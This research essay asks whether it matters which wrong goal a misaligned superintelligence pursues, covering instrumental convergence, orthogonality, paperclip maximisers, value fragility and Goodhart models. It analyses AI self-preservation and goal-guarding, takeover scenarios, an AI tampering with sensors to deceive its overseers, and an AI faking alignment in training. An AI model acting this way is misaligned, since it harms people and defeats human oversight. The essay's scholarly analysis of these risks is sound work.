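# Does it matter which wrong goal a misaligned superintelligence pursues?

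## What is being claimed, and what the terms mean

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Many writers on AI risk think that a misaligned superintelligence could take control of the world and use its matter and energy for its own goals. A good number of them add that it hardly matters what those goals are. On this view, called the indifference claim in this report, the result would have almost no value by human standards whether the AI filled the galaxies with paperclips, staples or some object that humans have no name for.

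Its best-known source is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a passage that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes in an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Yudkowsky wrote that any future without detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". The claim has three steps:

1. Unless its makers achieve some special success, a superintelligence will not have human values.
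2. A superintelligence that optimises almost any other goal will leave almost nothing that humans value.
3. Differences among those other goals therefore matter little.

Whether a superintelligence would have human values depends on what values engineers' methods produce. If it had some other goal, how much of value survived would depend on what it did with people and matter, and on moral questions about what is worth having. Someone could accept that AI systems will have strange goals and still doubt that all such goals lead to worthless futures.

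The conclusion also does not quite follow. A future with nothing that humans value can still contain a great deal that they abhor. If some arbitrary goals lead to dead matter and others to vast suffering, it matters enormously which one an AI has. The argument needs a further premise, that arbitrary goals also produce little of negative value. "Almost any" is a problem too, because a goal that is rare among all conceivable goals might be common among the goals that training actually produces. In that case, the exceptions would be the goals to study.

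### Final goals and the means to them

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. A miner may want gold for the money, while a collector wants the gold itself.

*The Basic AI Drives* (2007), by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, gives an early account of how the two connect in machines. It argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 conference presentation, illustrates this with a robot whose goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if someone switches it off, so its goal gives it a reason to prevent that. If someone rewrites its goal, its future self will neglect chess, so it has reason to guard the goal too. More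 space, time, matter and free energy would let it pursue chess more effectively, and nothing in its goal gives it a reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal.

The argument assumes an agent with consistent preferences, and Omohundro offered a reason to expect one. Take a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Such a traveller drives in circles, spends time and fuel, and ends up no better off by any standard of their own. Other agents can also profit from the inconsistency. A system able to rewrite itself therefore has an incentive to remove flaws of this kind, and the limit of that process is an agent that maximises expected utility. For each action *a*, such an agent computes

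EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over possible outcomes *o*, P is the probability of the outcome given the action, and U (the utility function) is a number for how desirable the outcome is. It then takes the action with the highest total.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that certain means raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The means he lists are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. On this account, even a modest-looking goal can lead to limitless acquisition. An AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then keep gathering resources to recheck the count as long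 as it expected no other action to serve its goal better. An AI whose goal concerns only its home planet could still harvest distant galaxies to build computers and defences, because it could expand by building one successful space probe that copies itself.

Bostrom noted exceptions. An agent that never meets anyone ready to exploit its inconsistencies may have little reason to remove them all, which weakens Omohundro's case for expecting fully consistent preferences. An agent that cannot expand easily, or that has rivals of similar power, may not benefit from acquiring more resources. Neither Bostrom nor Omohundro measured how many goals fall under "almost all" or "a wide range". Their case was informal and built on examples, and researchers only later tried to prove theorems about power-seeking.

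This supports the indifference claim only partly. It gives a reason to fear for people whatever goal an AI has, since humans might get in the AI's way and, as Bostrom remarks in a footnote, "certainly constitute physical resources". But it concerns only means. What an AI builds once it has the resources depends on its final goal, so two AIs that behaved identically during a takeover could go on to make very different universes.

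### Orthogonality, and the gap between possible and likely

The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom formulates it, is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. It is a reply to the objection that a truly intelligent machine would see that a goal like the chess robot's was pointless and choose a better one. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. An agent could be very skilled at all of these and use that skill to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to compute digits of pi for ever.

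Bostrom draws some support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire, but the thesis does not depend on Hume being right. An AI might recognise a moral truth and be somewhat motivated by it, but have a stronger standing desire for something else. Or it might plan extremely well but lack whatever faculty it needs to fully grasp moral truth.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate the argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The supplement's *Orthogonality* page starts from a mind that could work out how to make huge numbers of tiny titanium cubes if someone paid it enough. If the same calculations directly determined an AI's actions, it would make cubes for no further reason. It could score full marks in an ethics exam, but its knowledge of ethics would have no influence on what it did.

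All of this concerns what is possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis is about logical possibility and does not imply that any given combination would be easy to build, and Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point. Any string of letters could fill a book, but to predict what a library contains, one has to know something about authors and publishers. The goals of real AI systems likewise depend on who builds them, how, and with what intentions.

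*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people in the field often slide from the weak thesis, that unfriendly goals are possible, to much stronger ones. One is that there is a substantial chance of such goals. A still stronger one is that intelligence and goals have almost no relationship, so that an AI's goal is in effect a random draw from an immense space and is almost never compatible with human existence. But developers do not choose goals at random. The overwhelming majority want an AI whose motives suit humans, and the post suggests that such motives might not be much harder to build than any others. The post also reports a small poll, which shows little except that the term "orthogonality thesis" confuses people. In one version, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship,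 while in a differently worded version 10 of 13 chose answers about possibility.

The prediction that a superintelligence will lack human values therefore needs its own argument, and its defenders have offered more than one. Bostrom thought in 2012 that an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating pi, was "probably technically easier" to build than one with humane values. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks through many small corrections, most readily produces preferences that are complex, weird and unintended. On both views, human values will be missing by default, but the two views predict very different AIs. Both are predictions about engineering, so evidence from actual systems can support or undermine them.

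### Where the paperclips come from

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined AI whose only final goal is more paperclips. Its goal stands in for any goal that is worthless to humans. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) uses the example to show that artificial minds need not share human motives. It describes a superintelligence whose sole goal is "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible. Later in the paper, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the AI starts turning first the earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. The *Squiggle Maximizer* entry on the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum, credits the first mention to Yudkowsky, on the mailing list of a futurist group called the extropians.

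Yudkowsky gives a more exact definition in *Paperclip maximizer*. If *N* paperclips exist over the lifetime of the universe and the *i*-th lasts *t*ᵢ seconds, the agent's utility is proportional to *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*_N. Because this function is linear, the trillionth paperclip counts for as much as the first if it lasts as long, so the AI never has so many that it can leave the remaining matter to others.

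Many readers thought the paperclip story was about an AI that is carelessly told to make paperclips and obeys too well. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky has since said the original lesson was that people give an AI one goal and its internal processes converge on another that looks completely arbitrary to humans. That is why the AI has a newer name, squiggle maximiser, after the tiny molecular shapes it might happen to value. The shapes are tiny because an AI that counts instances of a pattern can make more of them from the same matter if each is as small as possible.

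Under this revision, nobody chooses squiggles, and perhaps nobody could predict them. The comparison is therefore among whatever goals a training process might produce, rather than between paperclips and something better that somebody could have chosen, as in the story of the careless instruction. Carlsmith uses "paperclips" even more broadly, for the effectively random outcome that extreme optimisation reaches when its target is slightly wrong. That usage presupposes value fragility, the contested idea that strongly optimising slightly wrong values yields a future of little value by the right ones.

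### A scale, three yardsticks and a choice of comparison

Let 0 stand for an empty universe and 1 for the best achievable future, with negative numbers for futures worse than empty. Futures are judged by human values on reflection, meaning the values that people would endorse after long, well-informed thought. The indifference claim is that arbitrary goals all lead to futures close to 0 on this scale. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) summarises a standard case for AI risk in order to dispute it. In Grace's summary, the outcomes that AIs with such goals want are "about as bad as an empty universe by human lights". The philosopher William MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) likewise groups human extinction and misaligned AI takeover together as futures of roughly zero value.

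A single number leaves out a good deal, because the reachable universe is so large that the fate of everyone now alive might barely affect the score. Bostrom pointed out in a 2003 paper that if the benefits of a friendly superintelligence were vast enough, even a tiny share would guarantee a person a very long and very good life. The same reasoning applies to an unfriendly one. An AI that left humanity a single star system and turned everything else into paperclips would score very near 0, but the people in that system might still consider themselves lucky.

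So it is worth asking separately what happens to people alive at the time, what happens to the rest of the reachable universe, and how much suffering results. The imaginary cases below show how much the answers can differ.

| What the AI does | People alive at the time | Rest of the universe | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone and makes paperclips | All die | Worthless | Little after the takeover |
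| Leaves humans one star system and makes paperclips elsewhere | Survive, perhaps in comfort | Worthless | Whatever humans cause or allow |
| Kills everyone and fills the galaxies with flourishing minds | All die | Perhaps of great value | Perhaps little |
| Spares everyone and runs vast numbers of minds in pain | Survive | Worse than empty | Immense |

A parent thinking of their children will see a huge difference between the two paperclip futures, while someone adding up value across the whole reachable universe will see almost none.

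Whether the goal matters also depends on which outcomes are being compared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human control would lead to a future worth 0.4, and that two misaligned AIs would lead to futures worth 0.001 and 0.01. People deciding how hard to work at keeping control stand to lose 0.399 to one AI or 0.39 to the other, and can safely ignore the difference. Now suppose that humans have already lost control and can influence only which of the AIs takes over. The better outcome is ten times as good as the worse one, and the 0.009 difference between them is all that people can still affect. If the worse AI would instead produce a future worth −0.01, the important comparison is with an empty universe, worth 0, because it would be better for nothing to exist than for that AI to take over.

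Human control is itself an uncertain benchmark. Yudkowsky's examples of ruined futures include one where people repeat a single perfect experience forever and one where they live inside machines that feed them pleasant illusions. Carlsmith has friends who endorse values of roughly this kind, and observes that if they still did so on reflection, they would in effect be paperclippers relative to Yudkowsky. Magnus Vinding argues in *Thoughts on AI pause* that nobody knows whether the risk of worst-case suffering is greater if humans keep control or lose it to AI. Someone concerned mainly with suffering could therefore agree that most misaligned AIs would leave a worthless universe and still not know whether to prefer one under human control.

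## Thought experiments about nearly right goals

Engineers who set out to build a helpful AI would presumably give it a goal closer to human values than a paperclip maximiser's, which has nothing in common with them. In *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), Yudkowsky rejected the hope that a nearly right goal would lead to a nearly ideal future. He argued that an AI could share almost all human values and still produce a future that humans would find worthless.

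### One missing value

Yudkowsky argues that valuable things exist because someone who values them works to create them, so they won't appear as by-products of making paperclips. Human values also have several parts, and he claims that for some of them, though not all, losing just that one would leave the future without value even if the others survived. An AI that lacked one of these parts would have no reason to restore it, because nothing would be missing by its own standards. If the AI already controlled everything, nobody else could correct it.

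A good future can still look very different from the present. Yudkowsky would welcome a galactic civilisation of beings unlike him, who trade in goods he cannot imagine, but he thinks it will only come about if something with the right values aims at it. The essay states this as a conclusion and leaves most of the supporting argument to his earlier posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*.

The essay does offer examples. The endlessly repeated experience mentioned earlier comes from a mind that has nearly all human values but no dislike of repetition. The pleasant illusions come from a mind that wants the feelings humans enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything. A third mind makes real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he does not know whether this last case is possible.

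In the boredom example, an agent that is unsure which option is best has reason to try several, but only to find the best one, so it has no reason to continue once it is confident. Suppose, for illustration, that the best experience it has found is worth 100 units an hour and the next best is worth 99. An agent that simply adds up units loses one for every hour it spends on the second, so it keeps repeating the first. Most humans would think the billionth replay worth very little. Yudkowsky observes in *In Praise of Boredom* that human boredom is selective. People don't mind that the laws of physics are the same every day, but they would find it tedious to play one level of Super Mario Brothers for ever, even if the pixels changed colour slightly each time.

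MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), from the institute that Yudkowsky founded, describes an alien species that shares almost all human values but has a much lower setting for boredom. These aliens might devote most of their computing power to repeating one peak experience with trivial variations. In this version the aliens still have the value, but at the wrong strength. The same document compares a goal system to a phone number. Dialing nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's number correctly does not reach a person who is 90% similar to him, and an AI whose goals are 90% right need not deliver 90% of the value.

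The phone number comparison illustrates the claim but gives no reason to believe it. One online commenter replied that if one entry in ten in a phone book is wrong, the other nine still work. Human values might resemble a phone book, or they might resemble a phone number, which is useless if one digit is wrong.

A LessWrong post, *On the fragility of values*, uses a toy model to show how much depends on the type of error. Let *U* measure how good a world is, and suppose it has a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy. To make sure that none of them is neglected, define *U* as the lowest of the hundred scores. Now let *V* be the same function with autonomy left out. An AI that maximises *V* has no reason to spend anything on autonomy, so *U* will probably end up near zero. (Multiplying the components together would have the same effect.)

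Compare an AI that maximises *U* + *W*, where *W* is some irrelevant extra that always lies between 0 and 1. Let *x* be the best world by *U* and *y* the world that this AI chooses. Because the AI prefers *y*,

*U*(*y*) + *W*(*y*) ≥ *U*(*x*) + *W*(*x*), and so *U*(*y*) ≥ *U*(*x*) − 1.

If good worlds score in the thousands, the loss is trivial. *V* looks almost identical to *U* because it omits only one term in a hundred, but the worlds that score highest on *V* are terrible by the standard of *U*. The number of correct parts in a goal is therefore a poor guide to how good its results will be.

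One commenter on the post objected that an AI may produce a lot of something without aiming to, as modern industry does with carbon dioxide. On this view, if autonomy is mainly useful as a means to other things, leaving it out of the goal might do little harm. Someone replied in the thread that industry mass-produces very few of the possible molecules, so one should not count on getting the right by-products.

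The examples also work only for readers who share Yudkowsky's verdict on them, and some do not. One reader wrote that it would be a good outcome to have their capacity for boredom removed and then a peak experience replayed for millions of years. Two of Yudkowsky's ruined futures contain vast amounts of pleasant experience, and the third contains none. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, would put the first two near the top of the scale of value and the third at zero. If the indifference claim covers nearly right goals as well as paperclips, it depends on rejecting hedonism.

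### Most possible goals, by what count?

In the comments under *Value is Fragile*, the economist Robin Hanson, who had read all of Yudkowsky's posts, still disagreed with "this his grand conclusion". He asked whether the universe had been very lucky to produce human-like values at all, or whether such values would only become unlikely at the next stage. Yudkowsky answered that people call evolution's path fortunate because they judge it by the values it gave them. This explains the apparent coincidence but leaves open how often another process would produce values that humans could also appreciate.

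Yudkowsky wrote that the "vast majority" of possible utility maximisers would settle into repetition. One commenter objected that this has no definite meaning without a specified way to list the possible utility functions and sample from them. There are infinitely many, so what counts as a majority depends on how much weight each one gets. A list that puts the simplest functions first will favour dull goals. Another commenter wanted the weights to reflect evolution, so that if one of two equally probable mutations drives the other to extinction, the survivor counts for far more. For AI, the weights would have to come from training rather than from a thought experiment.

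Another comment in the thread comes closer to an estimate by rating how likely two sorts of mind are to have three human traits. Its paperclip maximiser is one that arose from self-improving code, or that careless programmers made powerful enough to improve itself very quickly.

| Trait | Evolved alien species | Paperclip maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Something like pleasure and pain | High | Medium |
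| Boredom of the human kind | Medium | Low |
| Sense of humour | Low | Low |

The commenter bases the first rating on the claim that learning from reward and punishment can evolve more easily than reasoning about consequences. The other ratings get little support, as the next commenter complained. Still, anyone who accepts the ratings is no longer treating all non-human minds alike. If a future needs boredom to avoid endless repetition, it would be better to lose the galaxies to evolved aliens than to a paperclip maximiser.

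The ratings describe the AI's mind, not what it builds. A paperclip maximiser that felt pleasure would still fill the universe with paperclips, and would make more minds like its own only where they helped it do so. But it might make many of them, and if they could feel pleasure they could probably feel pain too. So even this crude table is relevant to how much suffering would result.

### How hard the AI optimises

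One commenter accepted that relentlessly optimising an imprecise goal would produce a dull universe, but only if a single agent gained and kept an overwhelming advantage. On this view, the danger depends on the circumstances as well as the goal. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) analyses the idea in more detail.

Carlsmith extends value fragility to any two agents, human or not, whose values on reflection differ slightly. Whether people's values would converge on reflection is a separate question. Two friends who disagree about the treatment of animals might reach the same view after long thought, and then neither would have anything to fear from the other's ideal future. If they still differed slightly, how much that mattered would depend on how fragile values are. Only someone who believes both that small differences survive reflection and that values are fragile has to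 expect other people's ideal futures to be nearly worthless. Carlsmith guesses that slightly different versions of one person would often converge, and he would not be surprised to find many other people's ideal futures "pretty great".

The best general argument Carlsmith has found for why small differences in goals would lead to very different outcomes is extremal Goodhart, which he sets out in the earlier essay *An even deeper atheism*. It is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it. Suppose a correct scoring rule and a slightly wrong one agree fairly well about ordinary options. A superintelligence searches a far larger space, where most options are unlike the ordinary ones. If the two rules no longer agree there, an option's top score on the wrong rule gives no information about its score on the right one. Its expected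 value is then that of a random arrangement of matter, which most people would consider worthless. The argument's weak point is the assumption that the agreement breaks down, and Carlsmith notes that it needs a good deal more about when and why this happens.

Pursuing one goal does not always produce a bad outcome by the standards of another. A paperclip maximiser's universe would fully satisfy an AI that wants at least one paperclip to exist, though a universe with one paperclip would fall far short of the maximiser's goal. An agent that cares even a little about other people's values might leave them a lot of what they value. People who care mainly about preventing suffering would not object much to a universe of paperclips, staples or rocks.

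How much optimisation it takes for two goals to lead to very different outcomes depends on how far apart the goals are. Making paperclips diverges from human values with very little optimisation, because even an AI that pursues paperclips weakly produces almost nothing that people want for its own sake. Carlsmith contrasts this with an AI that is trying to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wrong ideas of what those words mean. It might behave as its makers hoped in everyday work, and its mistaken idea of harm, for example, would lead it to favour something appalling only when it considered very unusual plans. Moral theories show the same pattern. Total utilitarians want the largest sum of welfare and average utilitarians want the highest average, but both would cure a disease. With a galaxy to fill, the total utilitarian might create an enormous number of modestly happy people,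 while the average utilitarian might create a small number of ecstatic ones.

For this reason, Carlsmith worries that always picturing misaligned AI as a paperclip maximiser makes fragility look more plausible than it should. This picture involves assuming that the AI has a consistent utility function, cares only about outcomes, follows no rules about how to achieve them, and cares about the distant future as much as about next week. It also involves assuming that the AI always wants more, whereas another AI might get 99% of what it wanted from a tiny share of the universe. Any of these assumptions might be false for a real system.

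The paperclip maximizer has a single, repetitive goal, but these two features matter less than they seem to. An AI that computed the digits of pi would never repeat itself, yet it would create nothing better than paperclips. An AI with fifty goals might share none of them with humans, or might share one and spend its resources on the other forty-nine.

The thought experiments work reasonably well for distant goals. If an AI controls the reachable universe and its only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, what it builds will be close to worthless by human standards, unless its own activity has some value. This conclusion assumes that the AI has a goal of that kind and pursues it without limit, but it does not depend on boredom or extremal Goodhart.

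Fragility could also affect whether an AI tries to take control. If humans would see its ideal future as worthless, it may see theirs the same way. Carlsmith argues that this matters little when a takeover would be very easy. An AI that expected to get 99% of what it wanted under human rule might still take over for the last 1%. But when a takeover is risky, an AI that likes the future humans would create fairly well has much more reason not to attempt one. So a goal closer to human values could make a takeover less likely, even if the AI would still ruin everything once it was in charge.

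### Many AIs instead of one

The future might belong to many AIs with different goals, none in overall control. Many people find this less worrying, and Carlsmith asks whether they should. The AIs might bargain their way to a compromise and then act like a single agent with a blended goal. Or they might divide the universe and each do as they liked with their own part, filling one region with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumb-tacks. For someone who wants none of these, this is little better than paperclips alone. Having more AIs makes it more likely that one of them shares a given person's values, but the chance remains small if the match must be exact.

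One reason for more hope is that competition might keep any AI from pushing its goal to the extreme where nearly right values go wrong. Carlsmith mentions this possibility but has trouble finding a convincing example. A reader of the essay suggested another reason, that diverse viewpoints protect against any one mind failing to consider something important. This is a good reply to the boredom example, where disaster follows because one mind with one blind spot decides everything. But it helps only if some of the other minds care about what the first has overlooked, and AIs that only want to make staples or thumb tacks would not.

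Another reader, replying to the earlier essay, compared adding AIs to population growth. If adding powerful beings with different values always made existing people worse off, then each new generation would harm the people already here. Yet the reader doubted that anyone would be better off with 800 million people on Earth than with 8 billion. The reader allowed that things could go very badly if the AIs were warlike or formed a natural coalition against humans. The comparison concerns the prospects of people alive at the time and has little bearing on the rest of the universe. It also draws on a world where people need one another's labour and laws protect them. Carlsmith thinks that if beings indifferent to human welfare hold nearly all the power, humans should expect to fare poorly, however many such beings there are.

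### The same argument applied to people

Extremal Goodhart applies to any two sets of values that differ at all, and people's values differ, so the argument isn't limited to machines. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith therefore asks how many people's values it counts against, along with those of AIs.

The usual explanations of why AI values would go astray seem to fit people as well. Soares expects the first artificial minds to be a tangle of kludges, whose eventual goals depend on the details of how they resolve their inner conflicts. Human minds are not obviously tidier. Yudkowsky points out that reality corrects a mind's false beliefs but not its values, so reflection can lead almost anywhere. The same would be true of a person who thought for a thousand years. Carlsmith also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track across the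 middle of a city and end up on opposite sides of the map. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness, and negative utilitarians, who want to minimise suffering, agree about most ordinary cases. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

The same reasoning applies to people. If two people both want to fill the universe with pleasure but define pleasure slightly differently, each might see the other as a kind of paperclip maximiser. A person's own values might also shift after reading a book or falling in love, so the reasoning, taken to its extreme, implies that nobody could trust anyone with the future except their present self. Carlsmith rejects this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would create a far better future than a paperclip maximiser would, and he takes the absurd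 result as a sign that at least one premise needs changing. He suggests that part of the problem is imagining anybody as an unchecked dictator of the universe. Human societies have never depended on everyone having the same values, and they rely heavily on limits to what any one person can do.

Defenders of the argument could say that humans are much more like each other than like AIs, and that they would agree closely enough after reflection. People do have similar bodies and genes, and much of their upbringing is similar. But Carlsmith calls robust agreement after reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". And if some degree of similarity is enough to make another human's future good, an equally similar AI should also be good enough, so the dispute is in principle about how similar the values are.

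If most human-run futures would be far from ideal, misalignment would destroy less value. MacAskill supposes, for illustration, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that a future in which it survives would be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Making survival certain would add 2% of the value of the best feasible future (0.2 × 0.1). Making every surviving future ideal would add 72% (0.8 × 0.9), which is 36 times as much. On these figures, replacing human control with a worthless AI future would lose 0.1, where the best feasible future is worth 1. An AI whose nearly right goals led to a future worth 0.2 would be better than human control, at least for the universe as a whole.

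### What kind of mistakes training makes

Grace starts from the same observation about people and draws a more hopeful conclusion. If humans would still disagree somewhat after reflection, then "human values" are a region, not a single point. Even one person might reach different values depending on how their reflection went. Letting an AI with values inside that region decide the future would be no worse, on average, than letting other humans decide it. Someone predicting disaster therefore has to show that the AI's values would differ too much from its makers' values, not just that perfect alignment is impossible, and nobody knows how much difference would be too much.

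Grace also thinks that Yudkowsky's examples involve the wrong kind of error. They show what happens when someone removes a whole component of human values, which is a mistake a person might make when writing those values down from memory, just as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. Machine learning systems instead learn from large numbers of examples. When Grace looked at faces from a website that generates them by computer, almost none were obviously deformed, though Grace had seen one made of neon green goo. If an AI learned human values as well as such systems learn faces, it might carry them out better than a human would.

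This objection applies less to MIRI's alien species, whose boredom is weak rather than missing. But a "much lower" level of boredom is still a large error, and the example gives no reason to expect training to produce it. Grace could not describe any slight difference that a well-trained AI would plausibly have and that would also be catastrophic. Valuing satisfaction a little too much relative to joy, for example, does not sound catastrophic.

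Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agree that some small errors are harmless. If the AI's utility function never differs from the right one by more than a small amount ε in any situation, the world it chooses is at most 2ε worse than the best one, by the same reasoning as in the toy model with *W*. But they expect the AI's goal to be almost perfect in situations that humans understand easily and completely wrong in some others.

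The main example is an AI that tampers with sensors so that its overseers wrongly believe all is well. Suppose its makers train it by rewarding results that people approve of. A bad situation that looks good gets the same reward as a good one, so more examples of the same sort will not remove the error. It would not help if the AI knew that people would hate to be deceived, because it could know this without caring, just as someone can get full marks in an ethics exam and still act unethically.

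Jenner and Treutlein think the comparison with faces fails for a related reason. A face generator imitates existing examples, but an AI cannot do something better than any human has by imitation alone, since nobody can give it examples of the result. The obvious method is to have it search for whatever scores highest on a learned measure of success. But if a computer searches for the image that a face-recognition system rates as most face-like, the result is not a face, even if the system is very accurate on photographs.

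How far this answers Grace depends on what future systems do. An AI that mostly imitates, or that avoids plans very unlike anything in its training, may stay within the cases where its learned values are reliable, but one that searches widely for the highest score will tend to find cases where they are unreliable. Grace also makes an important exception for a system that learns to recognise that it is in training and pretends to have the goal its makers want, since its real goal could be almost anything.

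A commenter on *On the fragility of values* thinks the whole problem came from planning to write human values into a machine once, with no chance to correct them later. The commenter argues that training corrects errors as it goes, and that it gives most human children good enough ethics. This is a real advantage over a one-time specification, but somebody has to notice the error while they can still fix it, and in the sensor case they would not notice it.

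The thought experiments show that a nearly right goal can be disastrous, but not that a typical one would be. The size of a mistake on paper is a poor guide to how bad the outcome would be. That depends on how wrong the AI is about the particular futures it would choose to create. Two AIs might pass every test their makers could devise, even though one has a slightly unusual idea of fairness and the other would deceive everyone whenever it could do so undetected. Anyone who had to hand over control to one of them would care very much which one it was.

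## Mathematical models of optimising the wrong goal

The boredom and phone number examples show that one mistake in a goal could ruin a future, but not what makes a mistake ruinous. Mathematical models can be more exact about this, because anyone who builds one has to state what people want, what goal the AI pursues, and what resources are available. How far a model's conclusion applies to real AI systems depends on whether those assumptions hold for them.

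### A goal that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a human who can change the world only through a robot. The human cares about *L* attributes of the world, such as health or free time, and always prefers more of each. Their amounts are *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*_L), and the human's utility is *U*(*s*). Because resources are limited, only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible, where the cost function *C* rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum level. The robot keeps changing the world to raise a proxy as high as possible. This proxy stands in for the human's utility but depends on only *J* of the attributes, where *J* < *L*.

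If these changes settle into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's goal ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could raise the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on something in its goal, so the state would not be final.

The main theorem gives conditions under which driving an attribute to its floor is a disaster for the human. For any level of utility, however low, the robot will eventually push the human to that level or below it, whichever attributes the proxy includes, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor and that extreme trade-offs are always bad for the human. The condition on trade-offs holds if, for example, costs and benefits add up across attributes, each unit has at least some minimum cost, and further units of any one attribute bring the human less and less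 benefit for their cost. It fails for someone who likes tea and coffee equally when both cost the same, because a robot that pursued only tea would do this person no harm.

The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. When the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. Using any other pair as the proxy also eventually leads to a loss of utility.

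The size of the loss depends on how low each attribute can fall. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each attribute. If no attribute can fall below zero, a system that puts everything into two attributes reaches about 7.1 of each, for a total of 14.1. Users lose about 30% of what they could have had, which is a serious failure but far from a worthless future.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies the model to a case where the floor is deadly. A powerful AI maximises people's consumption, but its definition of consumption omits something they need to survive, such as fresh water, oxygen or a tolerable air temperature. Supplying it uses up resources, so the AI cuts it to the floor, typically zero, and everyone dies. If the AI still needs it to produce the other goods, people survive until the AI invents a way to do without it. This result assumes that the AI wants the goods produced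 whether or not anyone is alive to use them. An AI that wanted living people to enjoy the goods would supply oxygen to keep them alive.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two remedies. If the robot holds every omitted attribute at its starting level, any gain in the proxy is a gain for the human. The human can also revise the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes they currently care about most. This guarantees improvement as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the human to keep up. Combining the two remedies leads to the best state possible. But revising the proxy requires that the human can still change the robot's goal. The theorem therefore describes an AI that has taken over, and guards its goal as Omohundro's chess robot would, better than it describes a system that people still correct.

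### Errors that dominate an extreme search

A goal can also cover everything people care about and still misjudge some outcomes. Carlsmith noted that extremal Goodhart needs an account of when a slightly wrong scoring rule stops agreeing with the correct one. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, provide one. Write the score that an AI gives an option as

*S* = *V* + *X*,

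where *V* is the option's true value and *X* is the error. Suppose the AI accepts only options whose score exceeds some threshold, and the threshold keeps rising. An enormous score could come from high value or from a large error, so the result depends on which of them produces extremes more readily.

Statisticians distinguish light-tailed quantities, such as height, from heavy-tailed ones, such as wealth. If two people's heights add up to 4.2 metres, both are probably tall, but if two people have two billion dollars between them, one of them probably has nearly all of it. Formally, a quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential curve as *x* grows.

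Suppose that value and error are independent. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than value, almost all enormous scores come from enormous errors. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to the average for all options, as if the AI had chosen at random. If instead the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options grows without limit as the threshold rises. Large errors are then so rare that a very high score is good evidence of high value.

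The paper is mainly about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. Developers train a reward model on people's judgements to score responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Because the reward model makes mistakes, they usually add a penalty for departing from the original version of the language model. They measure the departure by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two versions give to the same outputs.

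Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty does not guarantee more valuable responses if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. The trained model could behave as before except for very rare responses that the reward model wildly overrates. In a made-up example, one response in a million with an error of a trillion would raise the average score by a million. The penalty for such a small change in behaviour can be tiny, even though the responses are on average no more valuable than before.

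They also tested two fairly small reward models on 30,000 strings of random text and 16,000 texts written by a language model, and used a search method to look for strings with unusually high scores. Most of the results looked light-tailed, though one was ambiguous, and the search found nothing that a language model could gain by exploiting. This is mildly reassuring about those two models. But light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and the favourable theorem requires error and value to be independent, which they think is false in practice. They also expect that later sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors.

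"Catastrophic" here means only that optimisation leaves the outcome no better than the starting point. A language model starts from ordinary text, which is harmless enough, but for an AI choosing among all possible arrangements of matter, the starting point is a random choice, which would be worthless. The outcome can also be worse than a random choice. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the true goal's, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful.

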